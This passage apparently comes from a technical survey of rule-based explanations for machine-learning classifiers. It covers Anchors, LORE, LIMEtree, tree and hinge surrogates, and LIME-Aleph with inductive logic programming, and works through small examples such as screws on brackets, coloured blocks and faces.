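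Two numbers describe a rule A for an input x, where z is a randomly altered version of x:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A )

coverage(A) = P( z satisfies A )

Precision measures how reliably the rule preserves the prediction, and coverage measures how much of the neighbourhood it applies to. *MAnchors* (2025) formally defines the method as returning the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. For text, according to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default software looks for the shortest rule instead, because coverage can take a lot of computation. If a coin flip decides whether to keep each part of the text, the shortest rule also has the largest coverage, since every added condition halves the coverage.

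Suppose the factory camera now accepts a bracket if it has a hook and at least one of two screws. The photographed bracket has all three, and all eight masks are equally likely:

| Parts that the rule requires | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 1 |
| Hook | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Left screw | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right screw | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hook and left screw | 1 | 0.25 |
| Hook and right screw | 1 | 0.25 |

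The search starts with the empty rule, which applies to everything, and tries adding each part. The hook gives the highest precision, 0.75, but this is below the threshold, so the search adds another part. Either screw raises the precision to 1, and the search stops. The two finished rules are equally good, so sampling noise decides which one the user sees. Someone who reads "hook and left screw" does not learn that the right screw would also have worked, because an anchor is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

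With more parts, the method has to estimate precision from samples. It uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm designed to choose the best of several slot machines with as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule has an estimated precision with upper and lower confidence bounds. In each round, the algorithm tests the rule with the highest estimate and whichever other rule has the highest upper bound, using one altered input for each. The rounds end when the second rule's upper bound exceeds the first rule's lower bound by no more than a tolerance, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.1. The algorithm then keeps testing the first rule until its lower bound rises above 0.95 or its upper bound falls below 0.95.

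Certifying even a perfect rule takes about 60 queries, because a rule with a true precision of only 0.95 would have just under a 5% chance of producing 59 matching predictions in a row. The number is somewhat higher in practice because the algorithm checks many candidates repeatedly. The full method keeps the ten best rules at each step (a beam search) to avoid committing to a bad first choice, and discards any rule whose coverage is below that of the best anchor found so far. The explanations in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

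For images, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the rule's superpixels unchanged and laid another photograph over the rest. The altered pictures were bizarre, but they showed that the Inception network still predicted "beagle" with more than 90% confidence for a dog without legs, a dog underwater and a dog with a human body. The software library Alibi can either do the same or fill the superpixels outside the rule with their average colour.

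Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rules by simulating a user who applies each explanation to unseen rows of a table. The anchors' predictions were right 93.4% to 99.7% of the time across three datasets and three kinds of classifier. Two of the nine averages were slightly below 95%, which is possible because the guarantee covers the altered inputs, not new data. LIME's predictions were right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time, but the simulated user applied LIME's weights to every row, however far it was from the original. When the researchers had the user skip enough rows for LIME to match the anchors' precision, neither method had consistently higher coverage.

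Coverage is often small. The average anchor applied to between 1.1% and 28.6% of the rows, depending on the dataset and classifier. In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), Anchors' rules all exceeded the 0.95 threshold. Their coverage was fairly high for simple tree models but not for LightGBM, a more complex model made of boosted trees.

### LORE: a rule and the changes that would flip it

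LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations) also shows what would change the decision, which an anchor does not. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues designed it for tabular data in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018). It fits a decision tree to artificial neighbours of the input.

A genetic algorithm creates the neighbours. It starts with copies of the input, swaps values between pairs of rows, replaces some values at random and keeps the rows that score best. One run looks for neighbours with the same decision as the input, scoring each row z by

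score(z) = [1 if the decision is the same] + (1 − distance from x) − [1 if z is identical to x]

A row at distance 0.2 from the input with the same decision scores 1.8, one at distance 0.1 with a different decision scores 0.9, and an exact copy scores 1. A separate run gives higher scores to rows with a different decision. After ten generations, LORE combines the two groups, usually 1,000 rows in total, with about half on each side of the decision boundary. The tree therefore has plenty of data about where the decision changes.

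In one of Guidotti and colleagues' examples, a bank refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The tree path that leads to this refusal is the explanation: age at most 25, job = clerk, income at most 900. LORE then examines every path that leads to a loan and counts the conditions this applicant fails:

| Path to a loan | Conditions failed |
|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | 1 |
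| Age 18 to 25, other job | 1 |
| Age above 25, other job, income at most 1,500 | 2 |
| Age above 25, income above 1,500 | 2 |

The method reports the paths with the fewest conditions that the applicant fails to meet, which here show that an income above 900 or a different job would lead to a loan. Finding another job counts the same as earning 101 more, however hard each change is, and the method may suggest changing one's age or race unless someone rules this out. Such a suggestion can be useful to an auditor. According to one example explanation for a model trained on data about criminal defendants, a different race would lower the predicted risk.

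Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three datasets, with three kinds of classifier for each. LORE's surrogate gave the input the same class as the classifier more often than LIME's did for six of the nine classifiers, even though they let LIME use whichever number of features worked best. LORE's rules were about as precise as those from Anchors, had higher coverage and varied less between runs. For a support vector machine trained on German credit data, the average overlap between the features in repeated explanations was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors. For the same kind of model on the defendants' data, the overlaps were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.70.

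The suggested changes were much less reliable than the rules. LORE's trees agreed almost perfectly with the classifiers on the neighbours used to build them (0.993), but on inputs altered as LORE suggested, they agreed in only 58.8% of cases. LORE places these inputs just past the tree's threshold, say at an income of 901, so a small error in the threshold can leave the classifier's decision unchanged. One extra query to the classifier per suggestion would catch these failures, and applicants should receive only suggestions that pass this check.

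### LIMEtree: one tree for several classes

LIME's separate maps for each class can be hard to combine. If each surrogate can use only a few parts of the image, the three maps for the photograph of the dog and the guitar may highlight different parts. Sokol and Flach's *LIMEtree* (2020) instead fits one regression tree in which each leaf holds a probability for every class of interest.

Suppose a leaf contains two altered images. The classifier's probabilities for guitar, dog and everything else are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for one image and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the other. The leaf stores the averages, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These add up to 1 and stay between 0 and 1 because each image's probabilities do. A weighted sum has no such limits, and the equal-weight surrogate for the AND rule estimated −0.25 for the bare bracket. All the classes also share the tree's conditions, so a user can follow one path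 and see that replacing the guitar's body lowers the probability of "guitar" and raises that of "dog".

A tree with a leaf for every mask reproduces all the classifier's outputs on the masked copies exactly. An exact tree can need up to 2^d leaves for d parts, or 1,024 for ten parts, so in practice the user gives up some accuracy to keep the tree small. The three-part classifier from the section on fitting has the weights 0.60, 0.25 and −0.10. If all masks count equally, a tree that splits only on part 1 has two leaves and an R² of 0.83. Splitting both branches on part 2 gives four leaves and an R² of 0.98, and the exact tree has eight leaves.

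*Beyond Linear Surrogates* reports better fidelity for LIMEtree than for linear LIME, but trees do not always fit better than a weighted sum. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* included ordinary single-output trees in its tests on eight tabular datasets, and they fitted better than a weighted sum on six and considerably worse on the other two.

### Smoother surrogates for tables

An ordinary tree can only approximate a slope with a series of steps. The same paper proposes NDT-LIME to fix this. The method trains a decision tree on altered rows, rewrites it as a small neural network and replaces each yes-or-no split on a feature x at a threshold α with the smooth function

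tanh( γ (x − α) )

where γ sets the sharpness of the split. It then adjusts the thresholds and leaf values together to reduce the error, giving more weight to rows near the input. The black box in these tests was a neural network with four hidden layers, and the scores are R²:

| Dataset | Weighted sum | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
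| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |
| Average | 0.507 | 0.602 | 0.746 |

On average, the neural tree left roughly half as much variance unexplained as LIME's weighted sum. The weighted sum fit better than the tree on Ames Housing, and GLIME, which is also linear, fit better than the tree on Ames Housing (0.913) and Breast Cancer (0.825). The tree's explanations also varied more between runs on some datasets. On Digits, repeated explanations had an average similarity of 0.816, compared with 0.980 for the weighted sum.

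The paper argues that users can still follow a path through the neural tree and read off a rule. This is doubtful when γ is 1, as it was in the experiments. If features run from 0 to 1 and a value lies 0.2 above the threshold, a hard split outputs 1 but the smooth one outputs only 0.20. Every input therefore goes partly down both branches, and the rule on any one path describes only part of the surrogate's calculation. The stability scores also compare lists of feature importances, not rules.

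HF-LIME, the method in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, uses hinges, which are straight lines with a bend. A surrogate for a loan model might be

g = 0.10 + 0.04 × max(0, income − 30)

with income in thousands of euros. The estimate stays at 0.10 up to an income of 30,000 and then rises, reaching 0.50 at 40,000. The fitting procedure, called MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines), chooses the bends and can multiply hinges to represent interactions. HF-LIME also draws its samples directly from a ball around the input instead of drawing them widely and weighting them afterwards.

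Across five tabular datasets, three classifiers and six kernel widths, HF-LIME's RMSE was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average. Much of this gain comes from the sampling. LEMON, which samples from the same kind of ball but keeps a linear surrogate, had an error 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's. For a random forest on the Wine data at LIME's default kernel width, the errors were 0.376 for LIME, 0.124 for LEMON and 0.065 for HF-LIME.

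LIME is also a weak baseline here. Its error for a neural network on the Breast Cancer data was 0.985, whereas always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5, because the outputs are probabilities. The comparison with LEMON is therefore better evidence that the bends help.

A single hinge is easy to read and can show that income makes no difference below 30,000, which a weight cannot. However, HF-LIME's final output is a list of contributions per feature, which hides the bends. It uses each hinge's coefficient as its contribution, so an applicant who earns 25,000 would see 0.04 for income even though the hinge is flat there. Showing the formula would solve this if it had only a few terms. Neither paper tests whether people understand the explanations, so the measured gains are only in fidelity.

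These gains come from numerical columns and may not carry over to images. Each digit in an image mask is either 0 or 1, so there are no values in between where a hinge function could change slope. With masks, HF-LIME's surrogate would reduce to a weighted sum with interaction terms, and a smooth split would take only two values for each part of the image.

### AND, OR and matching again

For the two screws, a weighted sum gives AND and OR the same weights when all masks count equally. Rules and trees handle them differently:

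| | AND | OR | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor for the bracket with both screws | Both screws | One screw | Both screws |
| Coverage of the anchor | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Leaves in an exact tree | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Leaves for five parts | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Subset terms for five parts, without the constant | 1 | 31 | 30 |

(With five parts, "matching" means that all are present or all are missing.)

Anchors distinguishes AND from OR but gives the same rule for AND and matching. The rule is correct for both because both accept a bracket with two screws. They differ on the bare bracket, which the anchor doesn't cover. A tree can represent all three classifiers exactly. LORE's suggested changes also distinguish them if the two screws are treated as columns of a table and the tree is exact. For example, one of the changes that leads to rejection is "left screw missing" under AND, but "left screw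 missing and right screw present" under matching.

Anchors can also return nothing useful for an OR rule with many alternatives. If any one of five parts is enough, the classifier accepts 31 of the 32 masks, or 96.9%. The empty rule therefore passes the 0.95 threshold, and the explanation includes no parts.

A matching rule can be hard to find in either form. If the two screws are among 50 parts, requiring one of them leaves the precision at 1/2, the same as requiring a part that the classifier ignores. A beam of ten rules chosen at random would include at least one of the screws only 36% of the time. Otherwise the search keeps adding parts until it happens to have both screws, and the finished rule will probably contain parts that make no difference. A tree that chooses one split at a time has the same problem, as the boosted trees in ProxySPEX did.

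Weighted sums still work better when many parts contribute separately. A sum of ten parts takes eleven numbers, while an exact tree may need 1,024 leaves. If a classifier accepts a picture when at least three of five parts are present, five equal weights and a threshold describe it exactly. A tree needs 20 leaves to do this, and Anchors gives one of ten equally good sets of three.

Anchors become long near a decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model's prediction, made with a probability of 0.57, that a man earned more than $50,000. The anchor had nine conditions, including his country, age, sex, education and occupation, so it applied to hardly anyone else. It showed that the prediction was fragile, but they suggest that LIME's weights may be more informative in such cases. A tree fitted to both sides of the boundary can show which small change would flip the decision. But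 if the boundary runs diagonally across two numerical features, ordinary splits have to approximate it in steps, so a more accurate tree has to be larger.

### A separate rule for every pair of positions

Weighted sums, interaction terms, anchors and ordinary trees are all built from a fixed list of features, such as "the screw is present" or "income is at most 900". Rules built from such features are propositional, meaning they have no variables that can stand for any object in the picture. A statement like "some green block is left of some blue block" is therefore very long to write out.

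Suppose the features of the 8 by 8 grid record the colour of each cell. A propositional rule can then say "if row 4, column 3 is green and row 4, column 6 is blue, then yes". It needs another rule for every other pair of positions that fits the relation. There are 28 ways to choose a column for green and a column farther right for blue. Each block can be in any of eight rows, so the total is

28 × 8 × 8 = 1,792 rules

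For a grid with n rows and n columns the number is n³(n − 1)/2, which grows more than sixteenfold when n doubles. A narrower meaning of "left of" shortens the list but doesn't remove the problem:

| Meaning of "left of" | 8 by 8 grid | 16 by 16 grid |
|---|---|---|
| In any column farther left | 1,792 | 30,720 |
| Farther left in the same row | 224 | 1,920 |
| Directly beside it in the same row | 56 | 240 |

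A tree can share conditions between rules, but it still has to refer to individual cells. An anchor for one picture would be only one of the 1,792 rules, the one for the squares' positions in that picture. It would also be the same for a classifier that only checks whether both squares are present, because Anchors fits its rule to copies of the picture in which the squares never move. Ribeiro and colleagues say that their image alterations cannot be used to compare explanations across images.

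If the picture has exactly one green and one blue block, an analyst can use the column number of each as a feature. A tree with ordinary splits then needs only 15 leaves. Guidotti and colleagues mention that LORE could also use trees whose splits compare two features. Such a tree can test whether green's column is less than blue's column with a single condition, on a grid of any size.

This stops working when there are several blocks of each colour, because "green's column" no longer refers to one number. With four green and five blue blocks, the analyst would need columns for all nine and up to 20 comparisons, and a picture with a tenth block would not fit the table. A first-order rule avoids this by using variables, such as "the answer is yes if some green block A is left of some blue block B." Ribeiro and colleagues compare their search for anchors to inductive logic programming, which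 can learn rules of this form from examples. They didn't use it because it would have required too many queries to the classifier, especially for text.

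## Learning relational rules by rearranging the image

A search for first-order rules needs fewer queries if it has fewer parts to combine. LIME-Aleph, which Rabold and colleagues introduced with their pictures of green and blue squares, therefore runs LIME first and keeps only the highest-ranked parts. It then swaps these parts in pairs to test whether their arrangement affects the classification, which masking cannot show. It runs the classifier on each rearranged picture and passes the results to Aleph, a program that learns rules with variables.

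### Rules with variables

A first-order rule consists of predicates, which stand for properties and relations. In a family tree, male(ian) means that Ian is male, and parent(ian, tom) means that Ian is a parent of Tom. Names in lower case refer to particular people, while capital letters are variables that can stand for anyone. The rule

grandfather(A, B) ← male(A), parent(A, C), parent(C, B)

means that A is a grandfather of B if A is male and is a parent of some C who is a parent of B. The rule names nobody, so it works for families of any size.

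Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns such rules from background facts, positive examples and negative examples. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) uses a family of ten people as an example. The background facts record each person's sex and children. The pairs Ian and Kate, and Alan and Mat, are positive examples of "grandfather". Alan and Tom are a negative example because they are unrelated, and Jodie and Mat are another because Jodie is Mat's grandmother. The learned rules, together with the background facts, must imply every positive example and no negative one.

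In *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains*, a dissertation on this line of work, Rabold (2024) notes that ILP generally needs far fewer examples than neural networks. One of ILP's first practical successes, in 1996, was using molecular structure to predict which chemicals cause mutations. ILP is much less suited to raw images because someone first has to turn the pixels into facts.

### How Aleph learns a rule

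Aleph repeats four steps:

1. Pick a positive example that no rule covers yet, such as Ian and Kate.
2. Build the most specific rule for this example. Its body lists all the background facts connected to Ian and Kate, with variables in place of the names: A is male, B is female, A is a parent of C, C is male, C is a parent of B, and so on.
3. Look for a more general rule that uses only some of these conditions, and keep the one with the best score.
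4. Remove the positive examples that the new rule covers, and return to the first step until none are left.

As Rabold describes it, the search in the third step starts with no conditions and adds them gradually. The default score is the number of positive examples a rule covers minus the number of negative ones. For the four family examples, the scores are:

| Conditions | Positives covered | Negatives covered | Score |
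|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A is male | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A is a parent of a parent of B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both conditions | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If Aleph can't find an acceptable rule, it keeps the example itself, which explains nothing.

### A first attempt with drawings of graves

Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2018), in *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with ILP*, first combined LIME's approach with Aleph on drawings of ancient graves. A program drew each grave from a list of properties, so the facts were already available. Fixed rules, rather than a trained network, classified each grave as Iron Age or Viking Age. The experiment tested whether Aleph could recover known rules from a few examples, but not whether the facts could be extracted from an image.

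A grave was Iron Age if it had at least two of three properties: a narrow outline, thick corner stones and a northern orientation. To make the explanation local, the researchers changed Aleph's score so that each example counted

1 / (1 + d)²

where d is its distance from the grave they wanted to explain. An example at distance 1 therefore counts a quarter as much as one at distance 0.

For a narrow, north-facing grave with thick corner stones, Aleph learned from ten Iron Age and ten Viking graves that a grave is Iron Age if it faces north. This rule misclassifies a round, north-facing grave with ordinary corner stones. For another grave with the same three properties as the first, Aleph also learned a correct rule, that a grave is Iron Age if it is narrow with thick corner stones, but it kept the faulty one.

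In a second version, each grave contained a row of five stones, and a grave was Iron Age if three neighbouring stones increased in size from west to east. The stones in one grave were medium, smallest, smallest, small and largest, so the last three met the condition. Aleph found two rules. One matched a rule the researchers had built in, that the second, third and fourth stones increase in size, but it doesn't apply to this grave because the second and third stones are the same size. The other does apply, but it requires only that the fourth and fifth stones be larger than the third, so a grave whose last three stones are small, largest and medium would also satisfy it. Rabold suggests that unlucky sampling may be the cause.

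### LIME-Aleph step by step

In 2019, Rabold and colleagues applied Aleph to trained networks. Their method takes an image, a classifier, a number of parts k, an output threshold, and lists of the attributes and relations that the rules may use.

1. Run LIME and keep the k most important parts, which here are cells of the grid. In the dissertation's version, these can include parts with strongly negative weights.
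2. Calculate each part's average colour and replace it with the nearest colour that has a name, such as green.
3. Record which relations hold between the parts. For the block pictures, these are "left of", "right of", "top of", "bottom of", "on" and "under", where "on" means directly on top.
4. For each relation, swap the two parts in the image and write a description of the new picture.
5. Query the classifier with the new picture. If the output reaches the threshold, the picture becomes a positive example; otherwise it becomes a negative one.
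6. Give Aleph all the descriptions, including that of the original picture, and let it find a rule.

Take the picture with the green square in column 3 and the blue one in column 6, and suppose that the third part is a piece of red ground in column 8 of the same row. The three pairs of cells have six relations, because "green left of blue" and "blue right of green" count separately. Six inversions and the original make seven examples. But inverting either of two opposite relations swaps the same cells, so there are only four different pictures:

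| Cells swapped | Column of green | Column of blue | Green left of blue? | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | Yes | 1 |
| Green and blue | 6 | 3 | No | 2 |
| Green and ground | 8 | 6 | No | 2 |
| Blue and ground | 3 | 8 | Yes | 2 |

If the network has learned the relation, the rule "green is left of blue" covers all three positive examples and none of the four negative ones. The shorter rule "green is left of something" also covers two negative examples, because green is still left of the ground cell after swapping places with blue. Aleph therefore selects the rule that names both colours. A network that only detects whether both squares are present would classify all four pictures as positive, leaving Aleph with no negative examples to exclude by adding conditions.

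### Results for one relation and for a tower

The network that Rabold and colleagues trained to recognise "green left of blue" reached 93.47% accuracy on validation images. With k = 3 and a threshold of 0.8, Aleph found the correct rule from seven examples. In slightly simplified notation, it is

fits(P) ← part(B, P), green(B), part(C, P), blue(C), left_of(B, C)

The rule leaves out the irrelevant ground cell. The dissertation reports an equivalent rule for a second image. The threshold can affect such results. At a threshold of 0.9, the image that the network scored at 89.83% would have counted as a negative example.

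The second concept was a tower, a blue block with a green and a cyan block stacked on it in either order. The network was 98.70% accurate, but Aleph's rules were less successful. With k = 3, Aleph learned from eleven examples that a picture shows a tower if a cyan block is on another block. This rule was right for nine of them (81.82%). With k = 4, the rule was that a picture shows a tower if a cyan block is somewhere above a blue one. Both conditions are true of every tower, but also of some stacks that are not towers.

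The number of examples suggests what went wrong. Three stacked blocks have ten relations: "top of" and "bottom of" for each of the three pairs, plus "on" and "under" for the two pairs that touch. With the original picture, that makes eleven examples. If the cyan block was in the middle and the network classified every picture correctly, the results would be:

| Blocks from bottom to top | Examples | Tower? | Cyan on another block? | Cyan above blue? |
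|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, cyan, green (original) | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blue, green, cyan | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyan, blue, green | 4 | No | No | No |
| Green, cyan, blue | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Green, blue, cyan | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cyan, green, blue | 0 | No | No | No |

The first rule misclassifies both copies of "green, cyan, blue", and these two errors give exactly the published accuracy. The second rule classifies all eleven examples correctly but misclassifies "green, blue, cyan", an arrangement that no single swap can produce from the original. Rabold argues that the two rules together give a clearer picture of the concept, but "green, blue, cyan" satisfies both and still isn't a tower. He considers the choice of settings an open problem.

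The 81.82% is also a lenient score, because it was measured on the same examples that Aleph used to learn the rule. Testing the rule on new arrangements would be better. For the two squares, an analyst could even query all 4,032 possible placements.

### Rules that the swaps cannot tell apart

Suppose a classifier requires both squares to be present and the green one to be in the left half of the picture. It gives the same answers as "green left of blue" for all four pictures in the first swap table. LIME would select the same parts for both classifiers, so LIME-Aleph would return "green left of blue" for this one too, with a perfect score on the examples. Moving both squares two columns to the right would expose the mistake, because green would leave the left half but stay left of blue.

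Aleph couldn't have found the right rule in this case anyway, because "in the left half" was not on the list of attributes and relations. Whoever writes the list decides in advance what the explanation can contain. A longer list allows more rules, but also makes it more likely that several fit the same few examples.

A swap usually changes more than the relation it is supposed to test. If the top and bottom blocks of a tower trade places, each also changes its position relative to the middle block. Any of the three changed relations could then cause a fall in the output, and the analyst needs other swaps to find out which one did. The new description must also include all the changes, or Aleph will learn from facts that don't match the picture.

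The method also depends on LIME selecting the right parts, and it may miss parts that follow a rule like the matching rule for the two screws. LIME also can't help explain why a picture was rejected, because its map is blank when the squares are in the wrong order. In that case it makes more sense to start from an accepted picture or choose the parts by hand.

LIME-Aleph also explains one class against all the others. If the network classifies a rearranged photograph of a house as a tower, Aleph only receives the label "not a house". The network returns a probability for "tower", so an analyst could run Aleph again on the same pictures with "tower" as the positive class.

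### From blocks to photographs

Swapping works well on a grid because all the cells have the same shape, but superpixels vary in shape. If a long, narrow superpixel and a round one are swapped, each covers some of its new surroundings and leaves part of the other's old space empty. Rabold acknowledges that this keeps LIME-Aleph from being generally applicable. Finzel and colleagues' CoReX avoids the problem by using concepts from inside the network, so it is not a black-box method.

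*Enriching LIME with Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, 2023), a master's thesis written in 2018, tried Aleph on photographs of a goldfish and a school bus. People could use a website to label superpixels and the relations between them. Without these labels, the rules for the goldfish relied on colour names such as "olive" and "saddlebrown" and on the ID numbers of individual superpixels. According to Rabold, the labels made the rules easier to understand. But Rabold generated the examples much as LIME does, by altering parts of the image without moving them. A relation in one of these rules may therefore describe the photograph without affecting the classifier.

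With current image-editing tools, an analyst could move an object instead of swapping two patches. LIMEcraft already lets users move a part they have outlined, and an inpainting model could fill the space left behind. But the model might put the object back, as LaMa did with the rose hips. If the picture then showed a ball in both the new place and the old one, it would not be a fair test of the ball's position.

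Generative editors that redraw a whole picture from a written instruction could make unrequested changes, such as to the lighting or background. A sensible control would be to have the editor redraw the picture without moving any objects. If the classifier's output still changes, the editing itself is affecting the result.

### Near misses

A rejected picture can itself be a useful explanation if it differs only slightly from an accepted one. In 1970, Patrick Winston introduced such examples, which he called near misses, to teach computers concepts like "arch". An arch has two pillars that stand apart and support a third block. If the pillars touch, the structure is a near miss, and comparing it with a real arch shows that the gap is necessary.

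Rabold, Siebers and Schmid developed GenME to find near misses for rules learned by ILP. It starts with the rule as it applies to a particular example, such as Ian, who is a grandfather because he is male and is a parent of Tom, who is a parent of Kate. It then replaces a predicate with its opposite, such as "male" with "female", and looks for people who satisfy the new rule but not the original concept. This finds Jodie, Kate's grandmother. Replacing "parent" with "child" in both places instead finds Mat, Ian's grandson.

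GenME ranks near misses by how many names have to change. Jodie requires one change and Mat requires two, so Jodie is the nearer miss. The ranking matters because the basic test can be very permissive. Of the 96 pairs of people that are not grandfather and grandchild, GenME accepted eight as near misses for Ian and Kate. For a rule about which computer files are safe to delete, it accepted 68 of 80 candidates, only one of which required a single change.

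Rabold and colleagues also asked 73 people to rate four kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. A far miss is a negative example that has less in common with the original:

| Domain and purpose | Rule | Example | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family: understanding the concept | 4.97 | 4.52 | 2.93 | 2.19 |
| Family: understanding what it excludes | 2.95 | 2.62 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| Arches: understanding the concept | 4.45 | 4.70 | 2.70 | 2.36 |
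| Arches: understanding what it excludes | 3.25 | 2.73 | 3.95 | 3.82 |

People found near misses most helpful for understanding what a concept excludes, although for arches they were barely ahead of far misses. When participants chose between pairs of explanations, they most often preferred a rule plus an example in the family domain, and an example plus a near miss in the arches domain. The study collected opinions about helpfulness and did not test whether people who saw near misses classified new cases more accurately.

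GenME explains a rule rather than the classifier, so any mistakes in the rule carry over into its explanations. The rule "cyan above blue" accepts the stack "green, blue, cyan", so GenME could never offer that stack as a near miss, even though the stack would show what the rule gets wrong. With LIME-Aleph, the analyst can instead use a swapped picture that the classifier rejected. *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses* (2023) applies near misses to a harder visual problem, distinguishing facial expressions of pain from those of disgust in video sequences.

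### Networks that take relations as inputs

Extracting relations from an image is unnecessary if the network receives them as inputs. *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, by Ashwin Srinivasan, who also wrote Aleph, Lovekesh Vig and Michael Bain, studies such networks, called deep relational machines. For a molecule, one input feature might be whether it contains a seven-membered ring connected to another specific kind of ring. There are usually too many possible features to list, so the researchers draw them at random from descriptions of the training examples and leave out duplicates.

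To explain a prediction, the researchers collect examples with similar features and record the network's answer for each. They then look for the rule with the highest fidelity, meaning the one that agrees with the network on the largest share of these examples. Experts' judgements of relevance only break ties, so they can never justify a rule with lower fidelity. In the standard puzzle of telling eastbound toy trains from westbound ones, for example, an expert might judge the length of a car more relevant than its number of wheels. On real biochemical data, the researchers found that first-order rules could closely match the network's predictions within a small neighbourhood.

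The choice of features still matters, as the paper's train example shows. One rule classifies a train as eastbound if it has a car that is both short and closed. The paper splits this into two features, "has a short car" and "has a closed car", and treats the combination as equivalent to the rule. But a train with a short open car and a long closed car has both features without satisfying the rule, because the features don't have to refer to the same car. A network that receives only these features cannot distinguish that train from one with a short, closed car. A single feature for "has a short, closed car" would avoid this.

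## Learning relational rules from concepts inside the network

Swapped patches rarely fit each other's places in a photograph, so later methods leave the images as they are. They look for parts such as eyes or handles in the network's layers and work out how these parts are arranged in many different images. This gives an ILP program such as Aleph the facts it needs to find rules that reproduce the network's answers. Flügel and Mossakowski (2026), in *HyDI*, learned rules for 314 classes of chemicals directly from lists of atoms and bonds, but they consider such direct learning infeasible for images.

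Unlike LIME, this approach requires the analyst to read the network's internal values, so it does not work on a black-box classifier. Its rules also describe how the network treats a set of images instead of explaining a single prediction.

### Finding eyes, noses and mouths in a layer

A convolutional layer, the standard building block of many image networks, divides the image into a coarse grid and outputs a list of numbers for every cell. Each number comes from one filter, which responds to a particular pattern. A concept detector is a small classifier that takes the list for one cell and decides whether the cell belongs to, say, a nose. In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold and colleagues used linear detectors:

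nose detected if w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … > t

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the filters' outputs, and training sets the weights w₁, w₂ and the threshold t.

The detector has to be simple. A complicated one could find noses in the raw pixels, so its success would show little about the network. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) give this reason for using a linear model in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*. If a linear detector works, the network has already largely separated noses from everything else.

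Rabold and colleagues trained and tuned the detectors for each part on 452 images and tested them on 48, all with the part outlined. They averaged the weights from 15 training runs because separate runs gave different weights. The overlap between the detected and outlined areas was modest, at 0.35 for eyes in the network VGG16 and above 0.22 for every part in all three networks tested. But the method only needs a position for each part, which is the midpoint of the largest detected area (or of the two largest, for eyes).

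One part counts as above another if it is higher and the sideways distance is no more than twice the vertical distance. It counts as left of another if it is further left and the vertical distance is no more than twice the sideways distance. Both relations can hold at once. For example, an eye that is 30 pixels to the left of a nose and 40 pixels higher is both above it and left of it.

### One rule for a face

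To test the method, Rabold and colleagues built the Picasso dataset by pasting eyes, noses and mouths onto blank faces, either in their proper places or scrambled. Both classes contain pasted features, so a network cannot use the seams to tell them apart. Three networks learned from 18,002 images to distinguish proper faces from scrambled ones, and each classified more than 99% of 1,998 test images correctly.

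For each network, Aleph learned from 100 of those test images. They were the 50 classified as faces and the 50 classified as scrambled whose scores were closest to the boundary of 0.5. The networks were so confident, though, that even these scores ranged from 0 to 1. In simplified notation, the rule for VGG16 was

face(F) ← part(A, F), nose(A), part(B, F), mouth(B), top_of(A, B), part(C, F), top_of(C, A)

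Under the rule, an image shows a face if it has a nose above a mouth and another feature, C, above the nose. The rule doesn't mention eyes, but C must be an eye because no other features remain. If every feature lands in one of the four original places, the nose can go in any of the four and the mouth in any of the remaining three. That gives 12 arrangements, and only the correct one satisfies the rule.

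The method learned the same rule for ResNeXt-50. The rule for AlexNet requires something that is above the mouth, above the nose and left of the nose, but it does not require the nose to be above the mouth. It can still reject a face whose nose and mouth have traded places, because something does not count as "left of" the nose if its vertical distance from the nose is more than twice its horizontal distance. Suppose the left eye is 30 pixels to the left of the nose's normal position and 40 pixels above it, and the mouth's position is another 40 pixels down. A nose in the mouth's position is then 80 pixels below the eye, which is more than twice 30, so the eye no longer counts as left of it. The condition "left of the nose" therefore depends on the nose's height, which a reader would hardly guess from the wording.

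| Network | Agreement with the rule | Images on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 99.60% | 8 |
| AlexNet | 99.05% | 19 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.75% | 5 |

These figures cover all 1,998 test images, including the 100 that Aleph learned from. The overlap hardly matters, because even if every disagreement fell on the other 1,898 images, agreement on those would still be between 99.00% and 99.74%.

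A bigger problem is that the networks are almost always right. A rule that labeled every image correctly would agree with each network more than 99% of the time, whatever the network had based its answers on. The score therefore can't show whether Aleph found the network's rule or just the definition of a proper face. The images that a network gets wrong would be more informative, but there are fewer than 20 per network.

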